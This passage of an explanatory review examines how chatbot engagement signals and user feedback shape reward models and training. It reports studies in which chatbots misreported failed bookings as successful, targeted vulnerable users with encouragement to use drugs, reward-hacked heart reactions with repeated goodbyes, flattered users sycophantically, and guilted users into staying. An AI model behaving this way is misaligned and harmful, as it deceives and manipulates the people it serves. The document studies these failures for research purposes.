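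Part of that result may come from the questionnaire, which counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use. The disagreement with Milton and colleagues may also be smaller than it looks, because a young adult can feel dependent on a chatbot for coursework without finding it hard to stop using. In Milton's study, the people who felt dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. Suh and colleagues also note that heavy use can be purposeful and controlled. Both studies mean that a developer can learn little from a count of visits without knowing what the visits were for.

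A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by making it harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. These replies significantly increased engagement in a test on the general population. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such replies would raise p without making the conversation more valuable.

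The same paper describes an experiment that counts against treating companion chatbots as unusually addictive. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

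## A four-week trial of liking and wanting with AI chatbots

Researchers have to question the same users repeatedly to find out whether people still want a chatbot after they have begun to enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did so with British adults over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They borrowed the distinction between "wanting" and "liking" from addiction research and tested whether the two diverge as people get used to a friendly chatbot.

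They also had a practical reason. Developers usually collect approval ratings after a brief exchange, but people go on to use the model for months. If the appeal of a friendly manner wears off, early ratings will overstate how much people like it in the long run.

### One model in five strengths

The trial varied a trait that Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and tells the user more about itself over time. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal. If a user said they planned to resign, the relationship-seeking model might reply that it was nervous and excited for them, while the relationship-avoiding model might list the costs.

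Written instructions can produce either manner, but a user can undo them by asking the model to behave differently. The researchers therefore changed the model internally. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which, like other language models, processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. From thousands of pairs of friendly and impersonal answers, they computed a further list of numbers, v, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes friendly answers more likely:

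steered activations = original activations + λv

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly the model is steered, and the trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive values make the model friendlier, negative values make it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, even at stronger settings than the trial used.

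Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the trial. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships, or to debate UK policy. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

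| Question or task | When | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" to "like" | After every conversation | Liking |
| "Boring" to "engaging" | After every conversation | Liking |
| "Unhelpful" to "helpful" | After every conversation | Usefulness |
| "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | Every Friday | Wanting, and separation distress |
| How likely one is to seek AI companionship in future | Before the trial and at the end | Continued wanting |
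| Choosing whether to say goodbye to the AI | At the end | Attachment shown in behaviour |

Participants answered all the questions on scales from 0 to 100.

### What changed over four weeks

In the first conversation, people found the friendlier versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the colder ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Engagement ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, which accounts for slightly less than half of this change. Ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or nearly 4 points over the month. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage, so the early appeal of friendliness had little to do with usefulness.

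Attachment didn't fade in the same way. On Fridays, users of the friendlier versions were 6 points sadder than users of the colder versions that the week's conversations were over. At the end of the trial, they also rated their chances of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with friendlier ones, while people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

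Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness of λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with addictive substances, which typically cause stronger dependence at higher doses. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, not far below the most appealing dose.

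People who used the friendlier version scored about the same as those who used the less friendly one on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the difference may have arisen because the policy debates helped a little, not because the personal conversations did harm.

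### The 23 per cent who wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking (likeability and engagingness together) and one for wanting (the Friday sadness question). They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

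They interpret the 23.0 per cent as showing signs of developing dependency. However, the sorting ignores how steep the lines are, so someone whose liking fell by a single point over the month counts the same as someone who came to detest the model. Each person also answered the sadness question at most four times, so small random changes could decide which way a line sloped.

Liking fell for 41.1 per cent of participants and wanting rose for 68.2 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would still show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

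Comparing the versions gives better evidence, because random error should affect them all alike. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with friendlier versions − share affected with colder versions)

They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, such as between 25 and 21 per cent. When they compared people who discussed personal matters with a friendlier version to people who debated policy with a colder one, the estimate was one additional case for every 11 people.

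The first estimate is statistically fragile. The researchers used a one-sided test, for an increase only, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The estimate of 11 is firmer, with a p-value of 0.002. But changes in liking alone could explain much of both results. On average, liking fell with the friendlier versions and rose with the colder ones, so more users of the friendlier versions would be in the right-hand column of the table even if wanting had changed identically for everyone.

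### Sadness, attachment and courtesy

Kirk and colleagues adapted their question about sadness at the end of a conversation from research on human relationships, and they use the answers to measure both attachment and wanting. Attachment seems the better description, because this sadness is a feeling about a loss, whereas "wanting" in Berridge and Robinson's sense is a pull that a person may not consciously feel. People can be sad that a friend's visit is over without feeling any urge to phone the friend an hour later.

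The timing also fits a reaction to loss. Incentive sensitization should make "wanting" grow from week to week, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the fourth it meant the end of the study. Some people may also have been sorry that the study was over, since it paid £12 an hour and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed it. This could explain part of the rise across all versions, but everyone had the same pay, so it doesn't explain why users of the friendlier versions were sadder.

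Because participants were paid and followed a fixed timetable, their attendance couldn't show whether they felt a pull to return either. A closer test of "wanting" would leave people free to do something else and measure how hard they work for another conversation, as Gunschera and colleagues did with TikTok. The question about future companionship is somewhat closer to such a test, but it asks people to predict their own behaviour. Someone might expect to return because they have learned that an AI can be good company, a belief that supports a cognitive desire.

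The liking questions are also ambiguous, since a person can find a conversation engaging without enjoying it. Participants who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation, which is better evidence of enjoyment. The friendlier versions lifted mood by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, and their effect declined over the month.

To check the self-reports against behaviour, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. The pay was fixed, so those who accepted gave up time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent accepted. They rated their sadness at 65.6 on average, compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately, so for many people the goodbye was probably more than a courtesy.

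But users of the friendlier versions were no more likely to say goodbye, on average, than users of the colder ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version, but they were also common with the coldest, which kept the averages similar. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards, perhaps because some had hoped for a warmer farewell. That was about five times the share for any other version.

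The odds of saying goodbye were also twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't assign people to them at random, and about a tenth of the month-long group dropped out. Those who remained may have been fonder of chatbots from the start. The same problem affects the comparison of wellbeing after one conversation and after a month, but not the comparisons between friendlier and colder versions, which used random assignment.

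The trial therefore gives good evidence that the appeal of a friendly manner can shrink while people remain attached to the model. The evidence for "wanting" in the neuroscientific sense is much weaker, because nobody measured how strongly cues drew people to the chatbot or how much effort they would make to reach it.

### Other trials of repeated use

The closest comparison from 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues), found a partly different pattern. It assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a group without AI. One version affirmed whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral and the third challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions such as neglecting sleep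 or ending a friendship.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic version from the start, and this feeling grew with use, even though the model kept no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, the feeling of being understood declined. The two trials used different models, questions and styles of answer, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite trends.

Other ratings in Ibrahim's trial, including mood after each conversation, stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. But people consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. The effects of friendliness and agreement may therefore wear off at different rates. Kirk's trial can't separate the two, because turning up the steering vector increased friendliness and also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy.

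By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral version. It narrowed early and then stayed narrower, which doesn't look like "wanting" that builds up with each exposure. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask about sadness at parting, so their trial doesn't test Kirk's central result.

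Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar split between how people rate an AI and whether they would choose it again. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had preferred it. They may have found it better than they expected, so this too could be a change of belief.

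The other large study of repeated use is a 28-day trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 ChatGPT users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the type of chatbot and conversation they assigned had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but people who were already lonely or dependent may have used it more. Shi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants' preferences had shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In Kirk's trial, discussing personal matters likewise raised participants' interest in AI companionship, by 7.5 points compared with debating policy.

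A trial of short daily sessions may miss the people most at risk, because someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every evening may respond differently from someone who has to stop after ten minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of more than three million conversations, in which a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Signs of dependence were associated with very heavy use both in those data and in the 28-day trial.

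Most of the trials agree with Kirk's on wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people's emotional wellbeing was no different with the sycophantic version than with the other two. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion with word games for three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes one exception, a six-week study in which students with a companion designed to support wellbeing did better than students without it. A friendly general-purpose chatbot may do less for wellbeing than one designed to support it.

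Even without a change in wellbeing, a chatbot may affect how people see their other relationships. Ibrahim's participants were slightly less satisfied with their social lives after using the sycophantic version (an average of 5.51 out of 7) than after using the neutral one (5.70). They spent no less time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), however, links sustained AI companionship to less human interaction and, through it, to lower wellbeing.

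### What a first conversation can't show

A developer who relied on first-session ratings in Kirk's trial would have correctly concluded that users found the friendlier versions more engaging, but would have overestimated the lasting difference by a factor of almost three. The friendlier versions were still ahead at the end. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 12 more conversations, but such declines often level off, and nobody followed these users further.

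The size of the advantage matters when friendliness has drawbacks. Suppose a friendlier style makes a model 6 points less helpful, and the developer weights helpfulness and engagingness equally. On first-session ratings, the 11-point gain in engagingness justifies the change. By the twentieth conversation the gain is only 4 points, so the colder model is the better choice.

Early helpfulness ratings held up better in comparisons of friendlier and colder versions, but not in comparisons of topics. With each conversation, ratings for personal topics fell by 0.28 points relative to ratings for policy debates, or about 5 points over the month. The user with the catering plan might therefore rate the first conversation about resigning as more helpful than the twentieth, even if the chatbot's manner stayed the same.

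A month of conversations with a friendlier version affected people's interest in AI companionship and their beliefs about AI consciousness, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on either a month later. After four weeks, users of the friendlier versions leaned 5 points further towards thinking that AI systems really are conscious. A developer who tested each version on new users for ten minutes would not have detected either change.

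Kirk's participants each rated one version, whereas much of the feedback developers collect comes from comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a comparison with 500 other people, who had a short conversation with each of the three versions and chose the one they would most want to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic version kept its advantage over the neutral one in mood and perceived helpfulness. Waiting three weeks to ask for feedback would correct an overestimate of friendliness, but it might not make flattery less popular.

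## What reward models learn from these signals, and what training on them does

Over half of the people who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three chatbots chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A reward model trained on such choices would learn that people tend to pick answers like that chatbot's. It couldn't learn whether people picked them because they enjoyed them, felt a pull to continue or judged the advice to be good. Training a chatbot with that reward model would make such answers more common, whatever the reason for the choices.

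### What comparison data contain

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly what a reward model can recover from votes between two answers. For each prompt and each pair of answers, the data contain one probability:

P(A chosen over B) = times A beat B / (times A beat B + times B beat A)

Anything else a developer sees in the data, such as quality or helpfulness, is an interpretation of these probabilities.

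The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each answer has a single score, and that these scores determine how often people choose one answer over another. If people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, and B over C 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The formula multiplies these to get odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, so people should choose A over C 90 per cent of the time. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they judge this pair by its advice and the other two by tone, no set of scores can match all three results.

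Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest fit the formula allows. For a pair where people choose A with probability p and the reward model predicts q, the distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

distance = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Training minimises the average distance, so pairs that appear more often count for more. If the three pairs in the example are equally common, the best fit predicts about 62 per cent for A over B, 62 per cent for B over C and 73 per cent for A over C. The reward model's strongest prediction is then for A over C, the pair on which people were most divided.

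More data can't correct this kind of error. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average when the formula suited the data, and by 6.6 points when it didn't.

A reward model can also be less accurate on conversations unlike those it was trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public collection, and tested them all on the same broad set of instructions. The model trained on data from the same source as the test reached 82 per cent accuracy, while the two trained on collections that emphasise safety reached 74 and 75 per cent.

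### Two causes behind one score

Even a perfect fit doesn't reveal why people chose as they did. Suppose the appeal of an answer depends on how much people enjoy it and how strongly it draws them to continue:

score = "liking" + 0.5 × "wanting"

| Answer | "Liking" | "Wanting" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

B scores 0.2 higher than A, and sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55, so B beats A in 55 per cent of votes. C also beats A in 55 per cent of votes, even though people enjoy C more than A and B less than A.

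The numbers are invented, and a paid annotator's votes may contain little "wanting". But the same arithmetic applies to any two causes, such as warmth and accuracy. Saravanan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If two explanations predict the same votes, any test that uses only the votes will be wrong at least half the time when one of them is true.

A reward model is trained on the answers as well as the votes, so it might learn that people favour answers that end with a teasing question and answers that explain things clearly. It would still not learn that people favour the first kind because the question draws them on and the second because the explanation pleases them.

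### Preferences and mistakes

Observing more of what people do isn't enough for a developer to find the causes either, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of preferences and a "planner", the rule that turns those preferences into actions, including any biases and errors. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the preferences, because for any preferences, some planner would lead to the same behaviour.

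For example, a user who sends twenty more messages may want to send them and be acting perfectly rationally. They may instead want the opposite of everything they do and pick the worst option at every step, or they may have no preferences and simply behave this way.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last two explanations, though absurd, are simple, so scientists' usual preference for simple explanations would not rule them out. A full statement of the first of these needs only a description of the behaviour and the claim that the user wants whatever they do. A realistic account would also have to list what the user values and how they go wrong, for instance by staying too long when they are anxious. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe an explanation, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

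The result means that an observer needs some assumption about which actions are mistakes, and can't get it from behaviour alone. It doesn't make the absurd explanations likely. People make assumptions about each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Developers make one when they treat votes as a noisy but unbiased sign of which answer is better. These assumptions matter most with engagement data, because sessions of the same length can differ greatly in value, as in Kleinberg's model.

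### Reversed labels

Some votes are mistakes, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. To test how such errors affect a reward model, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 training comparisons. He trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with two billion.

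Wu then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons whose labels he had not changed. In the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of the training labels were wrong. In the larger model, it halved at about 33 per cent. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

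Arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose people choose the encouraging answer about resigning 75 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the labels are reversed at random. The share of recorded votes for it becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65 per cent. The fitted gap shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.62, but the encouraging answer still ranks higher. Random reversals move every probability towards 50 per cent, but they don't change which answer is ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. A reward model trained on unreliable labels ought to be less confident, so the halved gap is less worrying than it sounds. Wu also found that confident mistakes did not become more common.

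The reversals still did damage when Wu used the reward models to choose answers. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and picked the one that the reward model scored highest. According to a reward model trained on the original labels, picking improved the answers less as the share of reversed labels rose, and not at all at 50 per cent. The damaged reward models' own scores for the picked answers still kept rising with more answers to choose from. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent reversed.

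The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Distracted or hurried annotators are most likely to mislabel pairs with small gaps, so real errors may do more harm than random ones.

A bias that many annotators share would be harder to detect than any of these errors. If most annotators favour warm answers, the votes in the test set will too, so a reward model that has learned this bias will score well on that test set.

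### Training on heart reactions

Meta's reward model for heart reactions predicted them accurately but had side effects when used for training. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because it was linked to users staying. When the share of replies that a user marked with a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. These are correlations, so people who were already enthusiastic may have both left more hearts and come back more often.

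The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, but it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot, with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons, 0.3 on a safety reward, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. They tested all three on real users:

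| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer.

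The paper's introduction says that the training maintained helpfulness, but there was a modest loss. The average score fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher one. Those percentages mean little because reward scores have no natural zero, but the Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a preference rate. The gap between the original chatbot and the most heavily trained one is 0.25, which means that annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56 per cent of the time. At the lower weight the gap is 0.07, and the figure is about 52 per cent.

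The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both versions trained on hearts closed conversations more often than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye repeatedly.

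The signal was chosen partly because it went with people coming back, but training on it had therefore taught the chatbot to send them away. Han and colleagues reported how the training changed heart reactions but not whether it changed return visits. The hack exploited people's habit of reacting at the end of a chat. Those reactions had been a sign of a good conversation only because the conversation came first. The hack didn't depend on any split between "wanting" and "liking".

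### Selecting replies for engagement

Chai, a company whose app lets people chat with artificial characters, used engagement itself as the signal. Its researchers describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot.

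They compared three reward models over 30 days. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one. The third predicted both together. Each group of new users had one of these models, and the changes are relative to a group with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
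|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for longer conversations lengthened them, but selecting for accepted replies increased user retention about twice as much. A company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the model that improved retention least. So a developer who trains on one measure of engagement won't necessarily improve the others.

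The app sometimes asks users to rate a reply from one to four stars, and 84 per cent of ratings are four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero, while one trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8 per cent. Avoiding bad replies seems to have lengthened conversations more than aiming for the best ones did.

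Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves more. They didn't ask users whether they enjoyed the longer conversations or regretted the time, so their experiment can't show whether the extra engagement was good for anyone. Conversation length also depends on reply speed. Delaying replies by two seconds, without changing their content, shortened conversations by 6 per cent.

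### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and also brought better memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward flattery worse. Because the changes came all at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

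The thumbs reward is a plausible cause, since people rate sycophantic answers more highly in experiments, but it can't be the only one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI went back to a version from March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, counted that version among the recent updates that were too sycophantic.

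Their article, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also describes how OpenAI picked the April version from a handful of candidates. In tests on a small share of users, people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it anyway.

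Return visits could shape the model through this choice even if they weren't used as a training reward. Chai similarly changed its chatbot's behaviour without retraining it, by choosing among four replies. The effect is weaker with few candidates and stronger if a company repeats the choice with every update.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the launch. One asked whether a cafe serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The user with the catering plan could have received similar encouragement. It isn't clear why the test users had liked a version that others hated. The people who complained may have been unusual, or people may enjoy flattery in a single answer but find it irritating once they notice that everyone gets it.

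In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, but HH had also done well at bringing users back each day, so measuring over a longer period doesn't by itself favour better advice.

Some people stayed loyal to GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI planned to retire it in February 2026, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some protested, partly because they found its successor cold. The appeal had clearly lasted for this small group, but that doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

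### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied thumbs-style feedback without the other changes that complicate the GPT-4o case, but it had to use AI models to play the users, who talked to a chatbot and approved or disapproved of its replies. The chatbot was a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and the researchers trained it on the feedback after each round.

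In one setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip and disliked hearing about errors, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use in the first setting and falsely reporting successful bookings in the second.

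Since not everyone would realistically approve of harmful encouragement, the researchers also ran the first setting with only 2 per cent of users approving of it and the rest approving of sound advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and normal advice to the others, which earns the highest reward because it pleases both groups. It told them apart by cues in their descriptions, such as signs of being gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the result also held with other cues.

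Average approval would not reveal the problem, since nearly all users got good advice and liked it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either, because the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. This kind of targeting is less of a risk with paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

Williams and colleagues programmed the feedback to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would give such feedback. In a third setting, people who took up a harmful habit had a good experience right away and rated the chatbot highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiment does show that a chatbot can, without anyone intending it, find and exploit a small group whose approval is a bad guide to their interests.

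### When a mixed signal leads to harm

These cases suggest that feedback mixes pleasure, pull and judgement, and that training increases whatever the feedback rewards. Training could produce answers that people feel drawn to but don't enjoy or benefit from, though only if pleasure, pull and judgement vary separately among the answers that training can reach.

In the formula that combines "liking" and "wanting", moving from answer A to answer B lowers "liking" by 0.4 and raises "wanting" by 1.2. Since "wanting" counts for half as much, the score rises only because the gain is more than twice the loss. If the best alternative to A raised "wanting" by only 0.6 for the same loss of "liking", training would favor A. If the chatbot could write an answer with 1.4 of "liking" and 1.0 of "wanting", that answer would score 1.9, and training on the mixed signal would increase people's enjoyment.

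Nobody has measured these rates of exchange for AI answers. In rats, "wanting" is easier to increase than "liking", which is some reason to worry, but that finding comes from injecting drugs into the brain, and a chatbot can affect people only through words.

The components often move together. At Chai, selecting for longer conversations also reduced regenerated replies, about as much as selecting for accepted replies did. In Kirk's trial, liking and wanting tended to rise and fall together. When a question has one clearly correct answer, the same answer may be the most pleasing, the most useful and the one annotators judge best.

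However, two qualities that are positively correlated before training may not move together afterwards. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet helpfulness fell as they put more weight on hearts. The chatbot may have found replies, such as cheerful farewells, that earn hearts without helping. The researchers emphasise another possible explanation, that hearts took up part of a fixed training effort. Helpfulness had 70 per cent of the total weight in the original version but only 54 per cent in the version with the most weight on hearts. Training a further version with a meaningless third reward would have helped to separate these explanations, because it would have diluted helpfulness without rewarding farewells.

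The strength of the training matters too. With the lower weight on hearts, Meta's chatbot gained about a third as many extra hearts as it did with the higher weight and lost a little over a quarter as much helpfulness, and the researchers saw no obvious reward hacking. But most of the increase in goodbyes had already happened at the lower weight, so the chatbot's behavior was changing before anyone would have called its replies strange.

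Balancing several rewards can prevent some of this. Suppose a developer adds a second reward, equal to "liking" alone, to the mixed score. Answer A now gets 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and answer B gets 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, so training pushes the model toward answer A, which people enjoy more. A gain in "wanting" would have to be more than four times the loss in "liking" to raise the total reward.

Combining signals has had mixed results in practice. Chai's combined signal did at least as well on retention as either signal alone and kept most of the gain in conversation length. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update implies that its main reward had acted as a counterweight until the other changes weakened its influence. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded at the end of a conversation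 but not in the middle.

Williams and colleagues had less success when they mixed general safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the total, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who rewarded it. This is probably because the examples came from other kinds of conversation, so they did little to teach the chatbot to treat these users differently. The extra training did improve its results on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

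They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped more, but not reliably. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the conversations about drugs and other temptations, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to write them from borderline cases that got through.

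A second reward also has to measure something different from the first. If annotators and users both favour warm answers, adding their votes will strengthen the preference for warmth instead of correcting it. The correction in the worked example requires a separate measure of "liking", which a developer can't get from votes that mix it with "wanting".

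## Which state training should aim at, and how to collect feedback on it

A developer who could measure "liking" separately would still have to decide how much it should count. The user who wants to resign may choose the encouraging answer and enjoy it, yet endorse the cautious one after some thought. A good accountant would probably give them the cautious one. Measurement can't settle whether training should follow what users choose, what they enjoy or what they endorse on reflection, because that depends on what a chatbot owes its users.

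### Four possible targets

The case for serving what people choose rests on autonomy. Adults may run their own lives, even badly, and a developer who overrides their choices replaces their values with its own. The user also knows things that the chatbot doesn't, such as how miserable the job is and whether a relative would lend them money. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its public rules for its models, makes a similar argument. OpenAI wants its models to follow the applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It regards benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and doesn't want the models to pursue that goal on their own.

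But choosing between answers is different from deciding how to live. Someone who picks the encouraging answer hasn't asked for every future answer to be more encouraging. A chatbot can respect a user's decision to resign, and write the resignation letter, without being trained to make resigning sound attractive. People's choices also conflict. Some people overuse an app but would pay for a tool that limits it, and a developer who wants to respect their choices still has to decide which one to follow.

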